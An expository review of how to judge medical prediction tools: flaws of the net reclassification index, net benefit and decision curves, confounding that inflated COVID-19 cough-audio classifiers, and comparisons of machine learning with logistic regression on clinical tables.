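Exaggerated predictions can raise this index. Suppose a baseline correctly gives 500 people a 15 percent risk and another 500 a 5 percent risk. Of the 100 who become ill, 75 come from the higher-risk group. A new model adds no information but changes the two predictions to 25 and 2 percent. Among the ill, 75 predictions rise and 25 fall, which adds 0.50 to the index. Among the 900 who stay healthy, 475 fall and 425 rise, which adds 0.06. The index comes to 0.56, although the AUC has not changed and the predicted risks are now wrong.

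*A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (2014) reports the same problem in simulations, where the index could favour another model over the one that generated the data. Fan, Feng and colleagues showed in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (2015) that the index is likely to be positive for a useless marker even on a large independent test set, and warned that a high value may simply reflect a poorly fitting model.

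Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, measured how often this would mislead researchers. They repeatedly drew samples from a population of 10,000 people and added four markers with no predictive ability. The index showed a statistically significant improvement in 63 percent of the training sets and in 19 to 34 percent of the test sets. The likelihood-ratio test gave false positives at the expected rate of about 5 percent. They called for scientific papers to stop using the index's p-values.

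*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* takes the milder view that reclassification is useful when researchers define the risk groups in advance and the groups guide treatment. With a single cut-off, the index equals the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity. This version ignores changes in predicted risk that are too small to affect treatment, but it still doesn't account for how common the disease is or how much harm each kind of mistake does.

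### Net benefit

Net benefit takes both into account. It starts from the threshold t, the risk at which a doctor or patient would be undecided between acting and not acting. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a urologist who would carry out at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which means a threshold of 10 percent. Nine of those biopsies would be unnecessary, so the urologist must value finding the cancer about nine times as much as avoiding an unnecessary biopsy.

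More generally, let B be the benefit of acting on someone who is ill and H the harm of acting on someone who is healthy. For a person whose risk is exactly t, the expected benefit and harm are equal:

t × B = (1 − t) × H, so H/B = t/(1 − t).

If each true positive (TP) counts as 1, each false positive (FP) therefore costs t/(1 − t). Adding these up and dividing by the number of people tested, n, gives

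net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

A net benefit of 0.05 is as good as finding 5 ill people in every 100 tested, with no false alarms. Taking no action for anyone gives a net benefit of zero.

The threshold, t, depends on the treatment. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1 percent of patients. For a patient with a 10 percent risk, the benefit equals the harm, so t is 10 percent. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, t would be 5 percent.

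In an invented comparison, 10 percent of 10,000 people are ill, and t is 10 percent. A simple rule has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. An AI tool has a sensitivity of 74 percent and a specificity of 81 percent.

| Method | Ill people found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 700 | 1,800 | 0.070 − 0.180 × 1/9 = 0.050 |
| AI tool | 740 | 1,710 | 0.074 − 0.171 × 1/9 = 0.055 |

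The tool finds 40 more ill people than the rule and raises 90 fewer false alarms. Avoiding those false alarms is worth as much as finding another 10 ill people, so the tool's gain is 50 net true positives per 10,000 people tested, or one for every 200. The clinic would benefit equally from a method that found the same 700 ill people as the rule but raised 450 fewer false alarms. To measure incremental value, evaluators would do the same calculation for the rule and the tool combined.

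### What the gain costs

The clinic should switch from the rule to the tool only if it is willing to use the tool on at least 200 people to gain one extra net true positive. Baker (2024), in *Evaluating Risk Prediction with Data Collection Costs*, calls this number of people the test tradeoff. If the tool costs $5 more per person than the rule, each extra net true positive costs $1,000, which may be cheap for a treatable cancer and expensive for a mild infection.

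A tool may also need information that is unpleasant or risky to collect. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one case, assuming the test were perfect. If the answer for an MRI scan is about 30, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit of any model that needs the scan. The AI tool in the example gains 0.005 over the rule without this penalty. If it required the scan, its net benefit would be 0.028 lower than the rule's.

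### Decision curves

Doctors and patients have different thresholds. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a graph, the decision curve, that shows net benefit across a range of them. It includes the alternatives of acting on everyone and acting on nobody, which are often the cheapest baselines of all. For the invented rule and tool, which both give yes-or-no answers, the values are:

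| Threshold t | Rule | AI tool | Act on everyone | Act on nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.031 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.007 | 0.001 | −0.286 | 0 |

A doctor who would treat a patient at a 3 percent risk would do best to treat everyone, without using the tool or the rule. Between 5 and 20 percent, the tool beats every alternative in the table. At 30 percent, the tool does about as much good as harm, and the rule does more harm than good.

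Acting on everyone can be hard to beat. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 25 of 100 men who are due for a biopsy have dangerous cancer. A new marker would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three of the cancers. At a risk threshold of 10 percent, the marker's net benefit is 0.164, compared with 0.167 for giving everyone a biopsy, and it is better only at thresholds above about 11 percent. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two real prostate cancer models with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.67. Neither was better than giving a biopsy to every man with a raised blood test unless the threshold was above 30 percent, and few men would want to wait until their risk was that high to have a biopsy.

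A decision curve is useful only over thresholds that people might hold. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues use 5 to 20 percent, partly because about 4 percent of biopsies cause an infection. *Psychometric validation and predictive efficacy of a comprehensive depression risk model* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit for its student screening model at thresholds from 20 to 90 percent. At 90 percent, one false alarm cancels out nine correctly identified students, which makes little sense when the next step is a further assessment.

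Another problem is that the outcome a model predicts may be easier to measure directly. Liang and colleagues' random forest predicted the result of a nine-question depression form. Its AUC was 0.031 higher than that of linear models on a test set of 179 students, but the p-value of 0.042 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.061, so the gain could be close to zero. The model's inputs included a 20-question symptom scale and a seven-question sleep scale, so a university could get the result sooner by giving students the depression form.

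### Statistical significance and practical value

With enough data, even a tiny gain becomes statistically significant. *Complex models, marginal benefits* compared ways of predicting death within 24 hours across 2.16 million admissions to Danish hospitals. A machine learning model that used laboratory results and medical histories had an AUC of 0.932. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a clinical score based on bedside measurements, had an AUC of 0.902, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. But the model's net benefit was higher by at most 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients, or about one in 5,600. NEWS gained almost as much, 1.7 per 10,000, over a version without blood pressure and temperature. Net benefit can never exceed the share of patients who have the outcome, so gains will look small when deaths are rare. The model's value depends on how many of the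 additional predicted deaths staff could prevent and what the model costs to run.

Small studies have the opposite problem. If a clinic tested the invented rule and AI tool on 200 people, only about 20 would be ill. On average, the rule would find 14 of them and the tool 14.8. Chance could easily hide or reverse a difference of less than one patient.

A report of "no significant difference" does not mean that two methods perform equally well. To show that they do, researchers need an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They should choose it before seeing the results. They can call the methods equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides of zero. To show that an AI tool adds nothing worth paying for, they need only show that the upper end of the interval for its advantage is below the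 margin.

Suppose the clinic decides that the tool must produce at least one extra net true positive per 100 people, a gain of 0.010, to justify its price, and that the rule and the tool disagree on 20 percent of ill people and 15 percent of healthy people. If a study of 1,000 people happened to find the true gain of 0.005, its 95 percent interval would run from about −0.004 to 0.014. The result would not be significant, but the interval would still include gains large enough to justify buying the tool. With 10,000 people, the interval would be about 0.002 to 0.008, which excludes both zero and the 0.010 the clinic requires.

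Vickers and colleagues oppose any requirement that net benefit be statistically significant. In their example, a model tested on 600 men would spare a net 9 in 100 men a biopsy, but at a threshold of 10 percent its advantage over giving everyone a biopsy has a p-value of 0.058. Comparing two models whose net benefits differ by half as much would take 10,000 to 12,000 men. They argue that a doctor deciding today should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, and that uncertainty should determine only whether more research is worthwhile. But Cabitza and colleagues say that claims of superiority without confidence intervals and paired tests are "at best overstated".

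A doctor choosing between two free models gains nothing by picking the one with the lower estimate, so Vickers and colleagues are right about that case. A company selling an AI tool is asking the clinic to pay for the difference, so it should show how uncertain that difference is. A clinic with a rule that already works can keep using it until a larger study is done.

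## How confounding inflated the COVID-19 cough classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers hoped that a phone could detect the infection from a cough. Laboratory tests were slow and expensive, while a recording would cost almost nothing. *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) described a model built at MIT on recordings from 5,320 people and meant to find infected people even if they had no symptoms. MIT reported up to 98.5 percent accuracy, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Can an AI predict Covid-19 from cough sounds?* By July 2022, 93 papers had presented evidence that audio could reveal the infection, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90 on AUC or a similar measure.

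These scores did not show whether a recording was more useful than asking people how they felt. *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires* (Shimon, Shafat and colleagues, 2021) gave an early sign that it might not be. Its models were right 80 percent of the time with recordings of coughs and vowels, and 83 percent of the time with answers to six questions about symptoms.

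### How recruitment can create a signal

Recruitment bias arises when the way people enter a study depends on the things being studied. Suppose hay fever and COVID-19 are unrelated, and a study accepts only people who have at least one of them. Everyone in the study without COVID-19 then has hay fever, so a model could identify the uninfected by their sneezing. The model would fail on the general public, where hay fever is unrelated to infection.

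Statisticians call entry into such a study a collider because two separate causes lead to it. Looking only at the people who entered changes the relationship between those causes. If the causes were already related, this can exaggerate the link.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 2 percent are infected. Of the infected, 65 percent have symptoms, as do 20 percent of everyone else. A study recruits mainly through a testing centre, where people who have symptoms and test positive are the easiest to find.

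| Group | People in the town | Share who join | People in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 130 | 50% | 65 |
| Infected, no symptoms | 70 | 10% | 7 |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 1,960 | 7% | 137 |
| Uninfected, no symptoms | 7,840 | 10% | 784 |

In the study, 90 percent of the infected people have symptoms, compared with 15 percent of the uninfected.

Now take a model that can detect only one thing from a recording, which is whether the speaker has symptoms. It gives a high score to everyone with symptoms and a low score to everyone else. Pairs with equal scores count as half, so its AUC is

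AUC = (share of infected with symptoms + share of uninfected without symptoms) / 2.

This comes to (0.90 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.875 in the study and (0.65 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.725 in the town.

Researchers can remove the model's advantage by matching, which means keeping equal numbers of infected and uninfected people with the same characteristics. Here they would keep all 72 infected people, 65 of the uninfected people with symptoms and 7 of those without. Symptoms are then equally common in both groups, and the AUC falls to 0.5. The model is the same in all three tests, and it provides nothing in any of them that a question about symptoms would not.

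### The British study

The UK Health Security Agency set out to check the early claims with a much larger dataset. Between March 2021 and March 2022 it recruited volunteers from REACT-1, a survey that tested random samples of people in England, and from NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service, which mostly served people with symptoms. Budd, Baker and colleagues (2024) explain in *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* that the agency used Test and Trace to find more infected people, and at first concentrated on those who had tested positive.

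Recruitment made the infected and uninfected groups very different. In *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022) examined 37,018 participants from the first nine months. Test and Trace had supplied 13,035 of the 13,199 infected people, and REACT-1 had supplied 22,857 of the 23,819 uninfected. On these figures, knowing only how a person had joined the study would give an AUC of 0.97. The groups also differed in symptoms, which 97 percent of the infected and 23 percent of the uninfected had.

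The main analysis is *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* by Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2024. It covers 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive on a PCR test. Each participant read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times, coughed once and then coughed three times. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, including which people would go into the training and test sets, which left them less freedom to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

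The researchers trained three kinds of model. The table gives AUCs for one of the two best, a Transformer pretrained on about two million other audio clips.

| Test set | Sentence | Three coughs |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all participants | 0.846 | 0.809 |
| Standard test, with some places and languages absent from training | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| People who joined after November 2021 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
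| Matched | 0.619 | 0.577 |
| Matched, joined after November 2021 | 0.621 | 0.569 |

The result in the first row is similar to those in the earlier literature. For the matched test, Coppock and colleagues paired people who had joined by the same route and had the same gender and ten-year age band. Each pair also gave the same answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptoms. This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, and the AUC for the sentence was only 0.619, with a 95 percent interval of 0.594 to 0.644.

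The model that scored 0.846 had its own training set, so the cleanest comparison is between 0.800 and 0.619, which one trained model scored on different people. Training on matched data as well made little difference. The AUC rose to 0.635 on the matched test but fell to 0.604 on the later one.

A map of the model's internal representations also suggested confounding. On the standard test, infected people formed a cluster, but so did people with a cough. On the matched test, people still clustered by cough, age and recruitment route, but infected and uninfected people no longer formed separate clusters.

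### Symptoms, audio or both

A matched test measures what the sound adds to the matched characteristics, but health services don't screen matched populations. Coppock and colleagues therefore also made a test set that resembled the general public, in which 65 percent of infected people and, in the main version, 20 percent of uninfected people had symptoms. On this set, a random forest that used symptoms and personal details such as age and smoking had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio model. A random forest that used the same information plus the audio had an AUC of 0.787.

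The audio model's score is close to the 0.725 that the invented symptom detector would get in the same population. Symptoms could therefore account for nearly all of the model's performance, though this doesn't prove that it detected only symptoms.

Adding audio to the form data raised the AUC by 0.030, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance according to the DeLong test. The gain might shrink against a better model of the form data, because the random forest ran on default settings and its inputs left out fever and loss of taste or smell. These are two of the three classic symptoms of COVID-19, and the survey had asked about them.

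A second dataset, collected by researchers at Cambridge, included those symptoms. On its test set of 200 people, the form had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the British audio model trained on the Cambridge coughs and 0.66 for the Cambridge team's own model. On a version adjusted to resemble the general public, the form had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for audio. In the full Cambridge dataset, 84 percent of infected people and 49 percent of uninfected people had symptoms. A model that detected only whether someone had symptoms would therefore have an AUC of 0.675, almost the same as the audio models.

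Coppock and colleagues then asked how many infections each method would prevent. Their calculation resembles net benefit, but it measures benefits and harms in infections. Let p be the share of people infected, R the number of infections prevented when one infected person isolates, and c the harm of isolating one person. If a missed case does no extra damage, the expected benefit per person tested is

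p × sensitivity × (R − c) − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × c.

In the town above, asking about symptoms has a sensitivity of 65 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. With R at 1 and c at 0.02, isolating the people who report symptoms has a net benefit equal to preventing 8.8 infections per 1,000 people. If isolation is ten times as harmful (c = 0.2), it has a net loss equal to 28.8 infections per 1,000 people, and the town would do better to isolate nobody.

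When the researchers tried different values of p, R and c, the form with audio did better for some and the form alone did better for others.

### What remained after matching

The matched score of 0.62 was still clearly above chance. It could reflect a real effect of the infection on the voice, or an unmeasured confounder such as background noise or an unreported symptom. It could also reflect people's knowledge of their own results. Pigoli and colleagues kept only recordings that participants submitted after their test result, and most of those participants probably knew their result. Budd and colleagues note that a deliberate cough can vary with a person's surroundings and emotional state.

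In one of two tests for hidden confounders, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with that of the uninfected person who sounded most similar. With no infected people left in the data, a model that detected only the infection should have dropped to an AUC of 0.5. A simpler audio model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that part of its score came from something else. However, the people chosen as replacements may have had other illnesses that sound like COVID-19.

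For the other test they trained a model that was deliberately too crude to tell coughs from laughter reliably. They assumed that anything it could predict must come from a confounder. Once they removed the people this weak model classified correctly, the average of the main model's sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.59 to 0.51. But two audio models will often classify the same cases correctly, whatever they detect, so removing one model's successes tends to lower the other's score. Coppock and colleagues call the evidence from both tests inconclusive.

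### When matching is too strict

COVID-19 makes people cough, so a model that detects coughing is partly detecting a real effect of the disease. Matching on cough removes that effect from the test. That is right for a health service that already has a questionnaire and wants to know what recordings would add. It is too strict for a service that cannot use a questionnaire because people cannot report their symptoms or have a reason to hide them. For that service, the 0.733 from the simulated general population is more relevant than the 0.619 from the matched test.

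The matched test also provides little evidence about infected people without symptoms, the group MIT most wanted to find. Only about 63 of the 907 infected people in the test had no symptoms, and an audio model could in principle work better for them than for those with symptoms.

Some independent evidence suggests that the infection changes the voice. *SympCoughNet*, which presents a model that combines coughs with symptoms, cites a comparison of Persian speakers holding a vowel, in which infected and healthy speakers differed on seven of eight acoustic measures. Other respiratory infections might produce the same differences, though, because the comparison group was healthy.

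### Newer audio models

More recent models have not done better on the British data. *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested features from three pretrained audio models, two of them designed for health sounds, on the same 1,814 matched people and reported AUCs of 0.538, 0.542 and 0.577. The study put only a simple classifier on top of each model, so retraining the whole model might improve these scores.

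A popular way to teach audio models about health is to train them to link each recording to the speaker's profile of symptoms, age and sex. *RespiraMFM* (2026) uses this method to identify respiratory diseases. To test what the link contributes, He and colleagues repeated the training with profiles swapped between people of the same sex and infection status. For detecting COVID-19, the correct profiles changed the AUC by between −0.0003 and 0.013 compared with the swapped ones, and every confidence interval included zero. Across four datasets and three models, none of the 12 comparisons showed a clear gain or loss.

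The correct profiles did, however, make the speaker's sex much easier to recognise than profiles swapped without regard to sex. On the British data, they raised the AUC for recognising sex by 0.09 to 0.19. A model can therefore improve at describing the speaker without detecting the disease any better.

Some audio signals do pass a stricter test. According to Healthcare in Europe, Kieran Baker, one of the British researchers, said in 2023 that audio classifiers might still work in future and mentioned progress on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. COPD becomes more common with age, which also changes the voice. In *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026) re-examined a Swedish dataset of 68 people, originally described as having patients and controls within five years of each other in age. Counting people instead of recordings,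 they found that eight of the 37 controls they analysed had no patient that close in age.

They then repeatedly drew groups in which patients and controls were matched on age. In these groups, age alone had an AUC of 0.510, while the best model that used only sound had 0.717. The interval for that model is wide, from 0.552 to 0.859, and differences in recording conditions could still explain the result. But matching on age did not remove the signal, whereas matching on symptoms had removed most of the COVID-19 signal.

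Audio may be more useful for following one patient over time. Age, sex and ordinary voice barely change from week to week, so they cannot explain a sudden difference. Kafentzis and Arvaniti cite a study of 50 COPD patients in which speech distinguished flare-ups from recovery with 84 percent accuracy and did better than two standard symptom scores. Huddart (2026), *Baseline tuberculosis bacterial burden as a predictor of patient cough frequency*, used a phone app to count the coughs of 205 tuberculosis patients over their first 14 days of treatment. The counts fell during treatment and were higher in patients who had started with more bacteria. These results support monitoring people with a known disease, which is a different task from finding new cases.

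### X-rays, languages and familiar voices

A confounder can also be a feature of the hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from a third.

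The network could identify almost perfectly where an image came from. Ranking patients by institution alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. That ranking accounts for most of the network's apparent performance there, although its AUC of 0.815 at a new site shows that it had also learned something about pneumonia.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that COVID-19 X-ray models had the same weakness and failed at new hospitals. Models trained on hospital records can take a related shortcut by relying on doctors' actions, such as the decision to order a test.

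Language can also be a confounder in audio. Pigoli and colleagues point out that one early COVID-19 study took its uninfected speakers from countries with few infections. A model could have used their accents to separate them from the infected speakers.

The individual speaker can also be a confounder. Many datasets contain several coughs from each person. If some of a person's coughs are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can score well by recognising the person. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) notes that most earlier tuberculosis studies do not make clear whether they prevented this.

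### Choosing a method of control

The cheapest check is to train a model on the suspected confounders alone. Pigoli and colleagues did this with a logistic regression that used participants' recorded details, and compared it with a simple audio model:

| Test set | Recorded details | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Deliberately difficult split | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Matched | 0.59 | 0.60 |

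This check uses every participant, and the model can also serve as the baseline. A high score shows that confounders could explain the AI system's performance, but not that they do. The details still had some predictive value on the matched test, probably because the matching left out symptoms such as fever and loss of smell. Those symptoms may also explain part of the audio model's score of 0.60.

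Matching tests the explanation directly, but it discards data and controls only for what researchers have recorded. It reduced the British standard test set from 11,121 people to 1,814. Kafentzis and Arvaniti recommend reporting how well the confounder itself predicts the disease in the matched groups. A result near 0.5, like their 0.510 for age, shows that the matching worked.

Another option is to stratify, or score the model separately within groups of similar people. This can keep people whom one-to-one matching would discard, and it can reveal a group in which the model works unusually well. Coppock and colleagues calculated the AUC in 88 such groups within their matched data. In 84 of them the confidence interval included 0.62, so they found no sign of a strong signal in one part of the population. But some groups had as few as ten infected people, so their individual results are very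 uncertain.

Leaving the confounder out of the model's inputs does not work, because the model can still infer a person's age from the voice. Including age can cause a different problem. In the Swedish data, models trained with age scored between 0.531 and 0.679 on the age-matched groups, below the 0.717 of the best model trained without it. Kafentzis and Arvaniti attribute this to the models relying on age and learning less from the sound.

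Testing at a new site can expose confounders that nobody thought to record, such as a particular microphone or a hospital's labels. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection* (de Brito, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) largely balanced two cough datasets by age and gender. Its best model had an AUC of 0.82 on the first dataset, but models trained on one dataset and tested on the other had AUCs of 0.43 to 0.68. Symptoms may explain much of the 0.82, because the uninfected group in that dataset contained only healthy people. A poor result at a new site doesn't identify the cause, since the equipment, the patients and the quality of the diagnoses may all differ.

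A good result at a new site can also mislead if the new data share the old bias. The British model had an AUC of 0.818 on people who joined later through the same two recruitment routes, and only matching exposed the bias. For a tool like this, researchers should therefore first model the confounders, then match on those that predict the outcome, and finally test at a site that recruits people differently.

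Coppock and colleagues recommend that researchers record and share how people joined a study, along with their symptoms and personal details, and that they plan recruitment so that matching discards fewer participants. They also want studies to report what a classifier adds to standard methods, test it on people like those who will use it, weigh the benefits and harms of each result, and repeat the work elsewhere. Pigoli and colleagues add that researchers should watch for imbalances during data collection and recruit more people from underrepresented groups. In the British study, the most obvious gap was people who had symptoms but tested negative. In November 2021, eight months after recruitment started, the agency began inviting a random sample of everyone tested by Test and Trace, whatever their result.

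## Machine learning against regression, rules and questionnaires on records about people

The answers to the symptom form that outperformed the COVID-19 audio models make up a table, with one row per person and one column per question. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices keep much of their information about people in similar tables. Companies and researchers train AI models on these tables to predict who will fall ill, commit another crime or need help. The natural baseline is a logistic regression on the same columns, and flexible models such as random forests and neural networks often predict little or no better than it does.

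### Why tables leave little to gain

A logistic regression calculates a person's risk p from

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a recorded fact, such as age or blood pressure, and each b is its fitted weight. In this basic form, a fact's weight is the same whatever else is true of the person. Flexible models don't assume this, so they can learn that a drug is harmful only to people with kidney disease. A regression misses that pattern unless an analyst adds a term for the combination.

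Such combinations often occur in few people. If two unrelated risk factors each affect 10 percent of patients, only 1 percent have both. A flexible model that learns their combined risk will correct its predictions for that 1 percent, which may matter a great deal to those patients but barely changes the AUC. Hu and colleagues add that medical tables typically contain a small set of well-chosen measurements with nearly linear effects, which leaves few hidden patterns to find.

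Chance also limits how accurate predictions can be. Suppose a table records only whether people smoke, half of them do, and 30 percent of the smokers and 10 percent of the non-smokers develop a disease. The best AUC any algorithm can achieve is 0.66, because the table contains nothing that distinguishes one smoker from another.

Flexible models also need more cases. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest could need over 20 times as many events (patients who have the outcome) per predictor as a logistic regression. If ten events per predictor were enough for the regression, a regression with ten predictors would need 100 events. At a hospital where 10 percent of patients have the outcome, the regression would therefore need 1,000 patients, and the forest could need over 20,000.

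The information a model receives can matter much more than the choice of algorithm. *Information rather than architecture* (Wu and Wang, 2026) used 15 facts to predict which of 879 women referred for a close examination of the cervix had changes serious enough to treat. Only two of the facts had an AUC above 0.6 on their own: the laboratory's grading of the cell sample and the clinician's judgement from the images or the examination. The best of ten kinds of model, a pretrained network called TabPFN, had an AUC of 0.761, against 0.757 for logistic regression, and chance could easily explain the difference. Removing the clinician's judgement lowered every model's AUC by between 0.041 and 0.072. The data came from one hospital. The researchers did not tune the models, which may have lowered the neural networks' scores.

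The clinicians had missed 120 of the 242 women with serious changes. Wu and Wang gave the other 14 facts to a logistic regression and used it to select, for a second look, a fifth of the women the clinicians had judged negative. This would have caught 41 of the 120, compared with 24 for a random fifth, but would also have recalled 95 women who had no serious changes. The regression therefore added something to the clinicians' judgment, although more complex models did not measurably improve on the regression.

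### The 2019 review and later comparisons

The best-known evidence on tabular medical data is *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019). It covers 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome.

Many of the comparisons were unfair or too poorly described to judge. The reviewers looked for five problems: a biased or unclear test procedure, different predictors for the two methods, different ways of selecting predictors beforehand, different handling of measurements such as age, and a correction for rare outcomes applied to only one method. They rated a comparison at low risk of bias only if they could rule out all five.

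They measured differences on a logit scale, where logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). The last column of the table converts their results for a case where regression has an AUC of 0.75.

| Comparisons | Machine learning minus regression, in logit(AUC) | Machine learning's AUC if regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| All 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| 145 at low risk of bias | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
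| 137 at high risk of bias | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

Machine learning's average advantage came from the comparisons that might be biased. The interval for the other comparisons allows an average gain of about 0.03, so the review did not prove that the methods are equal. But the regressions were seldom strong. Only seven of the 71 studies reported checking whether a predictor's effect was nonlinear.

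Christodoulou and colleagues suggested noise as one explanation. Machine learning does well at tasks such as recognising handwriting, where the input almost determines the answer, but a patient's table of measurements rarely does. Parts of the review are dated, since 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used networks with a single hidden layer, which are tiny by current standards. The review also excluded images, signals and very wide data, so it provides no evidence about them.

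Hu and colleagues objected in 2025 that the review compared only AUCs and did not investigate when one method beats the other. They argued that no method is best everywhere and that better data would improve predictions more than more complex models would. They also cited a 2023 review in which 73 percent of regression models had been built on too few patients, so the evidence for regression can be weak too.

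Newer pooled results look much like the old ones. For obesity, *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* combined 14 studies and found average AUCs of 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for machine learning. For complications after doctors open a blocked heart artery, Nayebirad and colleagues, in *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods*, found larger gaps, such as 0.85 for machine learning against 0.75 for conventional methods in predicting major cardiac events, but none was statistically significant. A gap of 0.10 would be useful if it were real, but 86 percent of the studies of that outcome were at high risk of bias, so the data cannot show whether it is.

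*Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of pregnancy. The best machine learning models significantly beat the best regressions at predicting stillbirth (p = 0.03), but not preterm birth (p = 0.07) or babies being small for their age (p = 0.31). The stillbirth result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three outcomes, and almost all the studies were at high risk of bias.

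Individual studies are often too small to show which method predicts better. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, which covered 78 patients, the best and worst methods differed by 0.015 in AUC, about half the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. Small samples may also make machine learning results vary more. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke models, reports AUCs from 0.78 to 0.87 for regression and from 0.65 to 0.98 for machine learning, though the averages were nearly the same.

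The most serious new alternatives to regression are tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. Developers pretrain them on millions of simulated tables, and the models can then make predictions from a new table without further training. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared three of them with logistic regression on simulated patients, whose true risks are known. The regression included a penalty that keeps it stable when events are rare.

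In 40 to 44 of the 48 main scenarios, each new model's risk estimates were about as close to the truth as the regression's. The new models were clearly better only with 200 patients and an event rate of 3 percent, or about six events. One of them was clearly worse with 3,000 patients at the same rate. But Ebrahim's margin for "equivalent" was so wide that in 12 of the 48 scenarios even perfect predictions would have counted as equivalent to the regression's. In 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the new models had a clearly smaller error than regression in 25 to 38 percent and a clearly larger one in none. So they may well be worth trying on small medical tables, though the study measured calibration, not how well the models rank patients.

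### Heart attacks and strokes

A neural network predicted cardiovascular risk only slightly better than logistic regression even in a very large sample, which ought to suit flexible models. Weng, Reps and colleagues (2017), in *Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?*, compared four machine-learning methods, including logistic regression, with an American guideline score on the records of 378,256 British patients. The guideline score had an AUC of 0.728, logistic regression 0.760 and the neural network 0.764. Logistic regression thus achieved 89 percent of the network's gain, and the network's complexity added the remaining 0.004. Most of the improvement evidently came from using more of each patient's record and fitting the weights to British patients.

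In *Pre-existing and machine learning-based models for cardiovascular risk prediction*, a neural network had an AUC of 0.751 among 222,998 Korean adults, compared with 0.738 for an American score. The researchers developed the network on Korean data, so its small advantage may partly come from being fitted to the local population.

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020), a larger British study, tested whether different methods agree about the same patient. It compared 19 methods, 12 of them machine learning, on 3.6 million patients from 391 general practices. Across the whole population, the methods performed about equally well, with AUC-type scores of about 0.87.

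The models disagreed widely about individual patients. Pearson's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* describes patients whose ten-year risk was about 10 percent according to a conventional calculator. A random forest put their risk anywhere from 2.9 to 9.2 percent, and a neural network from 2.4 to 7.2 percent. Of the 223,815 patients whom the standard British calculator placed above 7.5 percent, 57.8 percent would have fallen below that threshold under another model. BMJ's *Further scrutiny needed before they are used to make clinical decisions* (2020) points out that an arbitrary choice of method could therefore change a patient's treatment.

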